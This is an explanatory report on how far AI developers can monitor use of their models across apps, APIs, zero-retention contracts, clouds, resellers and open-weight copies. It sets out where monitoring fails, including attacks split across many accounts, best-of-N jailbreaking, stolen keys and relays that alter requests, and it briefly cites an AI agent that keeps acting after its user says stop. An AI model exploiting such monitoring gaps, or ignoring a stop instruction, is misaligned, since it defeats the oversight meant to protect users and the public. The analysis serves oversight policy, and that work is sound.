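# How much AI use can be monitored: coverage gaps across apps, APIs, clouds and open-weight models

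## What monitoring AI use involves

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, monitor how people use them in order to catch misuse, like attempts to break into a company's network or requests for help with a biological weapon. Monitoring ranges from logging how much text an account sent, to using software to score each request for danger, to having an employee read a conversation. How much monitoring a company can do depends on how the request reached the model. Developers often sell one model through several channels, and different parties end up holding the records.

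A person might ask Claude Fable 5.2, a model that Anthropic put on general release in November 2026, about the weaknesses in a company's remote-access software. If they type the question into Anthropic's own consumer app, Anthropic receives and keeps it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* confirms that the company already retains consumers' inputs and the model's replies. If they instead type it into an assistant that a bank has built on Claude, the bank's software sends the question to Anthropic through an API (application programming interface, a channel by which one program sends requests to another). The bank can know who typed it, but Anthropic gets the text and the name of the bank's account, and may know nothing about the person.

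The bank could also buy the same model through Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several developers on Amazon's cloud, AWS. The stored question and answer would then stay inside AWS. Anthropic handles the stored data itself for a different product, Claude Platform on AWS, so knowing that a customer uses AWS isn't enough to tell who holds the record.

Only Anthropic's chosen hosts can run Claude, but some other developers publish their models for anyone to download. A person who asks a downloaded model the same question on their own computer doesn't send it to any company. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that the developer then has no central point from which to observe use and cannot take the model back.

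### Surfaces and parties

A deployment surface is a route by which people or programs reach a model, such as an app, an API, a cloud platform or a downloaded copy. A surface is first-party if the model's developer runs it and third-party if another company offers the developer's model on it. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, are available to download, so people can run it on suitable hardware.

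Four parties matter in monitoring: the developer that trained the model, the host that runs it, the customer that contracts for it, and the end user, the person or program that sends the requests. In the consumer app, Anthropic is both developer and host, and the end user is also the customer. In the Bedrock case, Anthropic is the developer, Amazon is the host, the bank is the customer, and whoever is typing into the bank's assistant is the end user.

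*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), an academic survey of ways to govern AI models while they are running, divides the roles a little differently. It separates the developer from the "deployer or integrator", the end user, and the "fine-tuner or scaffold-builder", because the company that trains a model is often not the one that serves it. Its "deployer" can be a cloud host or a bank with an assistant. For monitoring, these two need separate names, because one may hold records that the other never gets. Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on one's own examples) is better treated as something a party does than as a separate role, since a customer may do it on the host's platform, where the host can observe it, or a stranger may do it on a downloaded copy.

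The split between customer and end user also affects who does the monitoring. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, customers who have arranged to keep their content out of OpenAI's logs are responsible for making sure their own users follow its rules. These customers take on part of the monitoring by contract, though they may have far less experience of it than OpenAI.

### Levels of monitoring

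Usage metadata is the least detailed level of monitoring. It shows which account sent a request, when, how long the request and reply were, and what they cost. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all count the input and output tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in each request. Hosts need these counts for billing, so they usually keep them even under strict privacy arrangements. OpenAI classes such records as "system data", which it defines as containing no customer content. Its abuse-monitoring logs, however, may hold prompts and replies, as well as labels that classifiers have derived from them. These labels reveal something about the text even after the text has been deleted.

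Metadata alone can in principle reveal some misuse. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers watching for abnormal computing loads, which might work for tasks that are both prone to misuse and computationally intensive, such as searching code for vulnerabilities. Many legitimate customers also run very large jobs, and the paper leaves open whether such a load would be unusual enough for a cloud provider to notice.

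In live screening, a classifier scores the text of the request and the reply as the host processes them, and can block either. Plans from October 2024, still posted on the page for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, describe a classifier for replies that updates its score as the model produces each token, so it doesn't have to wait for the whole answer. Live screening doesn't require storing the conversation afterwards. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a policy page for the company's most capable models, states that real-time classifiers apply to all traffic to those models, including traffic under zero data retention, a contract term under which the host does not store prompts and replies after processing.

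Live screening can assess more than a single message. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), a research paper on misuse spread over many accounts, the standard monitor gives a suspicion score between 0 and 1 to the new request together with the model's context so far (the earlier turns of the conversation and, for an agent, its previous steps). Live screening can therefore detect a plan that unfolds inside one long conversation, but mostly can't detect one that someone splits across several.

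Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described such a case to reporters in August 2026. In her example, reported in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, a person asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could be innocent, and a network administrator might well ask both in a week. Together, though, they follow the steps of an intrusion, from finding a weakness to getting in and avoiding notice. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes her as saying that the questions, viewed together, may show that "somebody is actually attempting a cyber attack". A classifier that scores each conversation separately cannot make that connection, however good it is, because neither conversation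 contains the evidence on its own.

Linking requests made at different times requires retained-data monitoring, the analysis of stored prompts and replies. Within a single account, it can connect a question asked on Monday to one asked on Thursday. It also allows more extensive analysis than live screening, which has to finish while the user waits. Anthropic's 2024 plans included a flowchart in which a small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku at the time) scans everything and passes whatever looks suspicious to a stronger one (Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

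Some misuse is hard to recognize from a single request. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Any one variation may look like a clumsy question that the model rightly refused, so the attack becomes clear only from the series. Anthropic says state-sponsored espionage and data extortion campaigns also surface only over many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an AI agent on a long task that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop, a case in which the user has done nothing wrong. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote in a post reported by the technology news site The Stack that anomalous activity is "much easier to detect over hours or days of behaviour". These examples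 all come from companies explaining their data policies to customers. They show how such misuse could escape a check on single requests, but include no figure for how often it does.

A host that stores everything still has to correlate activity across accounts as a separate step. If the person in Houze's example asks the first question from one account and the second from another, a system that reviews each account separately will miss the link between them, as live screening would. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* assumes an attacker who can open any number of accounts and uses each to have an agent carry out one subtask of a cyber attack. Each subtask appears harmless in isolation. To detect the attack, a system has to compare activity from accounts with no declared relationship, among a far larger number of ordinary users. Metadata can help, since two accounts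 may share billing details, but the link between the subtasks is mostly in their content.

The last step is human investigation, in which an employee reads the material and decides what it means. Employees have narrower access to the material than software does, often by design. Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the conversations it stores for organisations that had to accept retention to use its most capable models. A small set of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled path, for example when an automated system has flagged something, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. OpenAI's documentation describes two arrangements that differ in whether people can review stored content. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it. Under Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, it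 keeps encrypted content on its own infrastructure but bars human review unless the law requires it. Knowing that a company keeps data is therefore not enough to tell whether its staff can read it.

### Who sent the request

These levels all link activity to an account rather than a person. Identifying the person requires separate evidence. Ansari lists "authenticated account identity and request tracing" among the mechanisms that all four vendors already run, but notes that it falls short of full regulatory know-your-customer checks, the identity verification required of banks. A login and a payment method show that some party controls the account, which in the bank's case is the bank itself.

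OpenAI's system data includes profiles of end users who access its services directly, such as a customer's own employees. Members of the public who use the customer's product are not direct users in this sense, and only the customer can identify them unless it passes on some identifier. The host might therefore have the full text of an attack and still need the customer's help to identify the attacker. A host can also verify a customer's identity thoroughly but have no access to anything the customer sends. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* treats identity checks, content monitoring and monitoring of computing patterns as separate tools for cloud providers, and reports that critics consider identity checks for cloud customers incompatible with privacy rules.

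### Coverage and detection rate

Coverage is the share of AI use that a given kind of monitoring reaches, whether or not it catches anything. The detection rate is the share of misuse in the covered traffic that the monitoring flags. People easily confuse the two because "we monitor all traffic" sounds like a claim about safety, although it describes only coverage.

Monitoring with lower coverage can catch more harmful requests if its detection rate is higher. Suppose 100 harmful requests arrive on each of two surfaces. On the first, a classifier scores every request and flags 20 of the harmful ones, so coverage is 100% and the detection rate is 20%. On the second, a better classifier scores only half the traffic, including 50 of the harmful requests, and flags 40 of those 50. Its coverage is 50% and its detection rate is 80%, and it catches twice as many harmful requests as the first.

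Ansari's survey gives a real example of this gap. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three vendors he examined most closely, all filter outputs in production. He rated output filtering against twelve kinds of adversary (three levels of capability, each in four roles) and judged it adequate against two, partly adequate against five and inadequate against five. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, not detection rates, so they don't measure how much misuse gets through, but they do show why the presence of a filter on a surface doesn't settle that question.

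A coverage figure also means little until one knows which level of monitoring it refers to. A surface can have complete live screening and no monitoring of retained data. The levels can depend on one another, too. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* describes a design that keeps and inspects logs only after an automated check with few false alarms has detected signs of misuse, which protects most customers' privacy. But both questions in Houze's example would probably pass such a check, so there would be no stored record in which to connect them.

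### Surfaces against levels

The table below shows the developer's access for each surface and level. "Yes" means the developer ordinarily has the access that the level needs, "no" means it doesn't, and "depends" means the answer depends on the contract, the model or the host. The table doesn't show detection rates. As an exception to the row for zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material and has people review them.

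The row for customer-held records refers to new schemes in which the developer's automated systems check stored conversations without the developer keeping them. By late November 2026, OpenAI was rolling one out and Anthropic had another in beta, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. In the last row, "no" applies only to the developer. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can monitor its own service.

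| Surface | Usage metadata | Live screening | Retained-data monitoring within an account | Correlation across accounts | Human investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Standard API | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| API with zero data retention | Yes | Yes | No | Depends | No |
| API with records held by the customer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | Depends |
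| Third-party cloud | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Fine-tuned or specially configured model on the developer's platform | Yes | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Open-weight copy run by others | No | No | No | No | No |

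## Consumer apps and the standard API

Developers normally keep what people type into their consumer apps and what customers send through their standard APIs, so monitoring can go furthest there. This stored content is limited as evidence because developers eventually delete most of it, and API records can show exactly what someone asked without showing who asked.

### How long consumer apps keep chats

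The table below gives the terms for personal accounts in the second half of 2026. They come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Work and school accounts can follow other rules.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | No fixed limit; the user can delete them | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
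| Deleted chats | Gone from OpenAI's systems within 30 days | Gone from Anthropic's systems within 30 days | Chats that human reviewers have seen stay for up to 3 years |
| Temporary chats | OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety | Not used for training; no separate period stated | 72 hours |
| Reasons for keeping content longer | Security or legal obligations | Flagged chats: text for up to 2 years, classifier scores for up to 7; chats used for training: up to 5 years, de-identified | Security, fraud and abuse prevention; legal reasons |

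For up to 30 days after a user deletes a ChatGPT or Claude conversation, the developer may still have a copy it can examine. A file saved to a ChatGPT library can outlast the chat it came from, because it stays there until the user deletes it separately. Courts can also extend retention. While The New York Times was demanding user data from OpenAI, the company told users that it deletes chats within 30 days unless it has to keep them for legal or security reasons.

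These periods limit how far back retained-data monitoring can go. Suppose the person in Houze's example asks about the software weakness in a temporary Gemini chat on Monday and about remote access on Friday. By Friday, the 72 hours have passed and the ordinary copy of Monday's chat is gone. In ChatGPT's temporary mode, both chats could still be stored. Google can keep some data for longer to prevent abuse, but that helps only if Monday's question looked suspicious at the time.

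Under its terms for flagged chats, Anthropic can keep the classifier's score for five years after deleting the text. Without the text, no one can check whether the chat was flagged correctly.

Of the three companies, Google is the most explicit about who reads chats. Human reviewers, including contractors, read some chats to improve Google's services, and reviewers also look at chats to keep Gemini safe and enforce Google's rules. Users can opt out of the first kind of review, but not the second, by turning off the Keep activity setting or using temporary chats. Google removes the link to the user's account before it sends a chat to contractors. This protects privacy, but presumably means that a contractor who finds something worrying can't look up what else the same person asked.

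The OpenAI and Anthropic pages cover how long the companies keep chats but not who may open them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted, describes how a suspected Russian espionage operator took over victims' WhatsApp accounts and suppressed read receipts so that the victims wouldn't notice. Anthropic's investigators probably got these details at least partly from the content of the operator's sessions, though the report doesn't specify whether the operator used a consumer app, the API or another route.

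### What the large usage studies cover

Developers also analyse stored chats to learn how people use their products. These studies are the largest public samples of AI use, but they leave out much of what a developer can monitor. Some of the missing data matters more for catching misuse than for describing ordinary habits.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a 2025 working paper by the company's economists and Harvard economist David Deming. The study covered only consumer use and drew on 1.5 million conversations, at a time when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. OpenAI counted every message on its consumer plans, about 2.6 billion a day in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. It estimated what the messages were about by running classifiers on a random sample.

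The sample excluded users who had opted out of having their chats used for training, said they were under 18, or weren't logged in. It also excluded deleted conversations and accounts that users had deactivated or OpenAI had banned. These exclusions make sense for a study of everyday use, but someone planning a crime is more likely than most to delete the conversation or be banned, so any rate of misuse in the sample would probably be too low for ChatGPT as a whole.

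An opt-out from training keeps a chat out of the study, but OpenAI's safety systems may still process it, so these exclusions shouldn't be counted as gaps in monitoring either. Google says openly that its safety reviewers may read chats that it doesn't use to improve its models.

Anthropic let outside researchers choose the questions in a pilot that it published in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the partners were a language technology lab at Stanford, a human information processing lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. They wrote questions such as "does the assistant push back on the user at any point?", and Anthropic's Insights tool had Claude answer each one for every conversation in a sample. The tool grouped similar answers into clusters, dropped any cluster with too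 few conversations or accounts, and gave the researchers descriptions and counts of the rest without showing them any conversations.

Stanford and Oxford each got results from about 250,000 conversations on Claude.ai, and METR from about 250,000 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The conversations and sessions dated from April and May 2026 and came from people on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. The Claude Code sample included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic also publishes aggregated data in its Economic Index, a recurring series on the work people do with Claude.

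The pilot shows that a developer can have a model read hundreds of thousands of stored conversations without an employee reading them, which is close to what automated monitoring of retained data needs. But the privacy protections make the published results unreliable for measuring rare misuse. If three people in the sample asked for help with a biological weapon, the tool would probably drop their cluster for being too small. Each study also drew its own random sample from a single period, and none followed the same users over time, so the studies wouldn't connect several chats that were part of one plan.

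Some clusters described violations of Anthropic's rules. Anthropic shared most of these with its partners and redacted the ones that explained how users had got around its safeguards. Including cuts for privacy and quality, the clusters it redacted or removed covered 4.28% of conversations for Stanford, 3.85% for Oxford and 2.96% for METR. Neither these percentages nor the sizes of the clusters about misuse are misuse rates. Anthropic warned its partners that Claude tends to assume the worst, partly because it is instructed to slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Claude will find a problem in every conversation if it is asked for one each time.

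### The API's 30-day log

A standard API customer's data is kept for a shorter time than chats saved in an app. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Many of its endpoints (the separate addresses for functions such as text replies, images or speech) follow this rule. However, OpenAI keeps no abuse-monitoring log for audio transcription or translation, and it keeps stored conversation objects until the customer deletes them. Some features also store data they need to work. The Responses API, for example, stores replies for at least 30 days unless the customer turns this off.

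Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* describes a similar rule for the API. Anthropic deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days unless the customer uses a service with longer storage, such as file hosting, or Anthropic needs them to enforce its policies or comply with the law. It keeps flagged material for as long as it does for consumers. Contracts can exempt a customer from these terms, and Anthropic's Covered Models have separate terms.

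As of February 2026, Google's *Abuse monitoring* listed a longer retention period of 55 days for Gemini API prompts, the context sent with them and the model's outputs. Authorised employees could review content that automated systems had flagged, and projects with continued suspicious activity could also be reviewed manually.

When logs are kept for 30 days, an investigator alerted on 1 November can read most of October's requests but not September's, unless something was flagged at the time. If an attacker spreads a project over several months and no single month's requests raise an alarm, most of the records can therefore be deleted before anyone investigates.

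### End users behind a customer's key

An API customer identifies itself with a key, a secret string that its software attaches to every request. If 10,000 people use the bank's assistant, all their questions arrive under the bank's key, and the developer may be unable to tell whether two questions came from the same person.

This makes it hard to act on misuse without hurting innocent users. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes the process it introduced with GPT-5, in which classifiers sort requests by risk. A customer whose requests repeatedly reach the high levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model. One persistent user could therefore cause the bank to lose its assistant.

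OpenAI's partial remedy is the safety identifier, a label the customer attaches to each request to show which of its users sent it. OpenAI advises customers to create the label by hashing the user's email address or internal ID, which converts it into a string that doesn't reveal the original. OpenAI can then link one user's requests and block only that user, without learning their name.

Identifiers are recommended but not required. They also don't carry over between APIs or sessions. If the bank's assistant handles text and voice through different APIs, the bank has to send the same identifier in both, or one person will look like two. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* allows a session ID for people who try a product without logging in, so they can get a new identity by starting a new session. When OpenAI blocks an identifier, the customer has to stop that person from opening another account.

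The scheme relies on the customer being honest. A legitimate business has a good reason to take part, because identifiers protect it from losing access over one bad user, but an attacker who is the customer can make up a new identifier for every request. OpenAI's documentation also ties blocking individuals to suspicious biological or chemical activity, so it's unclear whether the hacking questions in Houze's example would currently get a user blocked.

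Sometimes the person using an API key has stolen it from the customer. Anthropic describes criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a data theft and extortion group, who obtained AI API keys during their intrusions. An attacker used one of the stolen keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A standard 30-day log would cover that whole period, so the full text of those sessions could have been stored under the account of a company that had nothing to do with them.

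### Routers and resellers

Many applications send requests to a router instead of to the model's developer. A router offers models from many developers through one API. *KeyPooling* (2026), a paper on services that relay requests to models, cites an outside estimate that OpenRouter, a large router, handled about 2% of the world's monthly LLM tokens in May 2026.

OpenRouter's *User Tracking* describes how an application can send OpenRouter an identifier for each of its users. If the model developer requires a user identity, OpenRouter combines this identifier with others into a hash and sends only the hash. If the application sends no identifiers, all its users share one identity, and a block triggered by one user can affect the whole account. To identify the person behind a request, the model developer might have to ask OpenRouter which application sent it, then ask the application's operator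 who the user was.

OpenRouter discloses the route that requests take, but other resellers don't. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied what they call shadow APIs: services that sell access to proprietary models with their own keys, don't document where they get that access, and serve regions that the developers exclude. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers, starting from papers at two academic conferences and following the addresses in their code. Most of those papers' authors worked in places such as China, where access to some models is restricted. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, even though developers' terms forbid reselling keys.

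A researcher in this position may only be running a language benchmark, but the developer would see the reseller's account, where the researcher's requests are mixed with those of perhaps thousands of other people. If the developer bans the account, it cuts off all of them.

Resellers can also change what the developer sees. A relay has to decrypt each request before forwarding it, so it can read the text, alter it or send it to a different model. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, sent the same requests to the official APIs and to 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did. The researchers couldn't tell whether those relays had added hidden text or just counted differently. If the relays added text, the developer's log would record instructions as the customer's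 even though no end user had written them.

Some API requests may never reach the developer whose model the customer is paying for. Zhang and colleagues ran identity tests on 24 endpoints from three resellers, known as shadow APIs, and 11 failed. On a medical exam benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API but only about 37% through each reseller. Such identity tests can't prove which model answered, and a low benchmark score could have other causes, such as changed settings. When Wu and colleagues first tested relays, 7 of the 10 cheaper ones and 2 of the 10 others behaved differently from the official model, but some results changed when the test was repeated 11 to 18 days later.

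Both studies probably understate how obscure this market can be. Wu and colleagues required an English interface and payment by card or PayPal, which excluded relays that take only cryptocurrency. Their tests also couldn't establish whether a relay stores conversations, so a reseller may hold the only record that connects a person to a request, or no record at all. The studies' figures are counts of services and papers, which give little idea of how much traffic resellers carry.

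### The distillation accounts

Anthropic's best-documented case of hidden users involved other AI companies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to do it with Claude.

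That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily produce. The individual prompts also looked ordinary. In one of Anthropic's examples, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights with complete and transparent reasoning, much as someone preparing a sales report might. The prompt became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

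The content could therefore show that someone was extracting Claude's abilities, but identifying who required other evidence. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their platforms. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and Anthropic traced them through metadata to specific researchers at the company. Metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of the MiniMax campaign fitted the company's public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, the campaign moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

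Resellers made monitoring harder. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the labs got around this with commercial proxy services. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, so a single account might contain both. The networks also spread their requests over Anthropic's API and third-party clouds, so banning one account had little effect and monitoring the API could reveal only part of the activity.

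These are one company's accusations against its competitors. Anthropic described its evidence but didn't publish the underlying records with its post, and its count of fraudulent accounts includes only those it found. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to the law and policy site Just Security. This similar complaint makes the general pattern more believable, though OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek.

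Several of Anthropic's responses concern accounts rather than the text of requests. It built tools to find coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, shared technical indicators with other labs and cloud providers, and tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it says people had exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts. Illicit distillation has continued despite these measures. In September 2026, Anthropic reported another case, the only misuse case in its latest review to involve its most capable models, Fable and the Mythos class.

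## Zero data retention and Anthropic's 2026 retention rule

Some business customers have zero data retention (ZDR) contracts, which remove even the 30-day log. If an alert about such a customer arrives the morning after a conversation, investigators can no longer read the conversation.

### How zero data retention works

Customers need the host's approval to get ZDR. Anthropic offers it to some enterprise API customers. OpenAI offers it to approved businesses that build its models into their own software, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Axios reported that people on ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans can't get it.

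Anthropic's ZDR approval covers the API and products that use the customer's API key, including Claude Code. Unless the contract says otherwise, it doesn't cover beta products or Claude for Work, the chat service for organisations. A bank could therefore have ZDR for an assistant it built on the API while Anthropic still stored its employees' Claude for Work chats.

Some API features also need storage to function. Anthropic keeps files uploaded through its Files API until the customer deletes them. For prompt caching, which saves the model from reprocessing text it has already read, Anthropic keeps limited metadata and a hashed form of the prompt. When a customer asks for replies in a fixed format, Anthropic keeps the format's specification for up to 24 hours, but not the prompts or replies. Some batch requests can also override ZDR.

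Suppose the bank has ZDR and the person in Houze's example sends its assistant an ordinary text request on Monday, asking about a software weakness. The question reaches Anthropic under the bank's key, a classifier scores it, the model answers, and Anthropic discards both the question and the answer. It keeps the usage record and, to enforce its rules, the classifier's result. On Thursday, the person asks about remote access and the same thing happens. Anthropic now has two token counts and two classifier results, both presumably low, and nothing to show that the questions are related.

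Without stored text, the host therefore loses retained-data monitoring within an account and human investigation, since a reviewer would have nothing to read. It can still correlate accounts by billing details, timing and, at Anthropic, classifier results, but less effectively because it can't compare what users asked. It also keeps usage metadata and live screening.

Both companies make exceptions. Under ZDR, OpenAI still has people review images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic's exception is broader, letting it store inputs and outputs where it needs them to comply with the law or combat misuse. But this can help only once Anthropic becomes suspicious, because Anthropic can't recover text it has already discarded. For earlier conversations, an investigation would depend on the bank's own logs of the assistant, if it has any.

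### From an internal study to the June rule

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of developing better principles for data retention. In the original text, now in *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic warned that giving every customer zero data retention (ZDR) would "greatly hamper our efforts to detect misuse attempts" and make it harder to learn from real use. It promised an internal report by 1 April, and wanted to work out which customers should get which terms and how ZDR could stay safe as models improved.

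Staff sent the finished report to Anthropic's leadership on 29 March, according to the update log of the Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company's published safety goals (Anthropic, 2026). On 5 May, Anthropic announced that it wouldn't set a new public goal on retention, because it was already working on a "major project" to change its practices for certain future models. The report was internal, so outsiders couldn't see the evidence behind the decisions that followed it.

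The new rule took effect on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic would keep prompts and replies for 30 days on every platform that offered these models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), an analyst firm's advice to corporate clients, warned that the rule overrode customers' existing ZDR agreements and that customers couldn't opt out for these models.

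The rule in effect ended ZDR for two models, but customers could keep it for older ones. On Anthropic's own platform, customers set retention separately for each workspace, a division of their account, so the bank could open a workspace for Fable 5 and leave its other workspaces unchanged. Nothing changed for consumers or standard API customers, whose text Anthropic already stored.

Anthropic's main reason was that some attacks become visible only over many requests, which is also its general reason for monitoring retained data. Another reason was specific to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with extra safeguards on Fable, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Someone who got past those safeguards could presumably reach much of what Anthropic otherwise reserved for approved partners. Forrester lists two further purposes, finding new jailbreaks and reducing false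 positives (harmless requests that the safeguards wrongly block). Fewer false positives would directly benefit customers.

In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* added stolen credentials to the argument. A thief with the bank's key can send requests that each look ordinary. To detect the theft, Anthropic has to notice a change from how the bank normally uses the model, which requires some record of normal use. Such thefts do happen, as with the account that attackers used for about three weeks with a stolen key.

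Anthropic's reason for choosing 30 days is less clear. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the company argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" without explaining why it should be 30 days. The number matches Anthropic's existing limit for ordinary API traffic, which may be the whole explanation. Forrester noted that it also matches a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government before release, and suggested that safety monitoring and government visibility had moved closer together. That connection is weak, because the order, as Forrester describes it, covers access to models, not to customers' prompts.

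### How customers reacted

Microsoft reportedly restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 within a day. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* cites a 10 June Reuters report, itself based on The Verge, that Microsoft was limiting access while its lawyers studied the new terms. According to The Free Press Journal, the restriction applied to the model menu in the internal versions of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, which is narrower than some headlines implied. Employees could still choose other Claude models because those ran under ZDR.

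TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) still described the restriction as "reportedly" in place on 11 June. The evidence is consistent but mostly second-hand, and these early accounts do not give the outcome of the legal review. Microsoft was in an odd position because other companies could get Fable 5 through its Foundry platform.

The second well-known refusal is better supported. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reported that ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of abstract reasoning tests for AI, declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the private test questions. This fits ARC Prize's standing policy of requiring a ZDR agreement with every model provider it tests, since a leaked question could end up in training data and no longer measure whether a model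 can handle something new.

Anthropic had promised not to train on the retained text, but ARC Prize's policy doesn't make an exception for such promises. The refusal may not have lasted, because in July The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compared the models on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's newest test, which suggests that some result for Fable 5 existed by then. Either way, a rule Anthropic introduced for safety had hindered independent testing when Fable 5 came out.

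The number of customers who declined to use Fable 5 is unknown. DeepLearning.AI's comparison of the two companies says only that "many businesses" did. Some could keep ZDR by switching to the latest version of Opus, because Anthropic said it wouldn't impose a similar rule on that model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

### The August admission and the September retreat

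Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, according to the ai.rud.is security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In a passage quoted by Axios, the company said it expected the retention rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". It maintained that retention was essential for defending against attacks spread over multiple requests.

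Companies rarely publish this kind of information about their own policies, and it makes the security argument somewhat more credible. Anthropic was losing business over the rule, so it probably believed the rule worked, although this doesn't show that the belief was correct.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, didn't follow. The next week, it reaffirmed that eligible businesses could use its most capable models with ZDR, and previewed Private Safety Processing, its scheme for monitoring across requests. A day later, according to The Stack, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic appeared to confirm reports that Anthropic would move its monitoring onto customers' infrastructure.

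Anthropic announced that scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. It wasn't ready, so Anthropic offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 in the meantime. The universal 30-day rule had lasted twelve weeks. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price* judged ZDR and lower prices to be the release's big win for customers, ahead of the coding improvements Anthropic advertised.

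In late November, the rule still applied by default to six Covered Models: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic kept prompts and replies for at least 30 days, and longer during a safety investigation or when the law required it. Under the exemption, eligible customers could use ZDR with the three Fable models, but not with Mythos, and only for their own internal business applications. Some products built on Claude could also offer this option to their own eligible business customers.

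Anthropic described this arrangement as temporary and reserved the right to change or withdraw it, including in response to misuse. Its policy page has a form for requesting the exemption but doesn't list eligibility criteria or the number of organisations using it, so the share of Fable traffic without retained-data monitoring in autumn 2026 is unknown. Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that an early version of the replacement, EFS, was due on Monday 23 November and would keep the 30-day requirement but store the records in the customer's own cloud.

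### Whether live screening is enough

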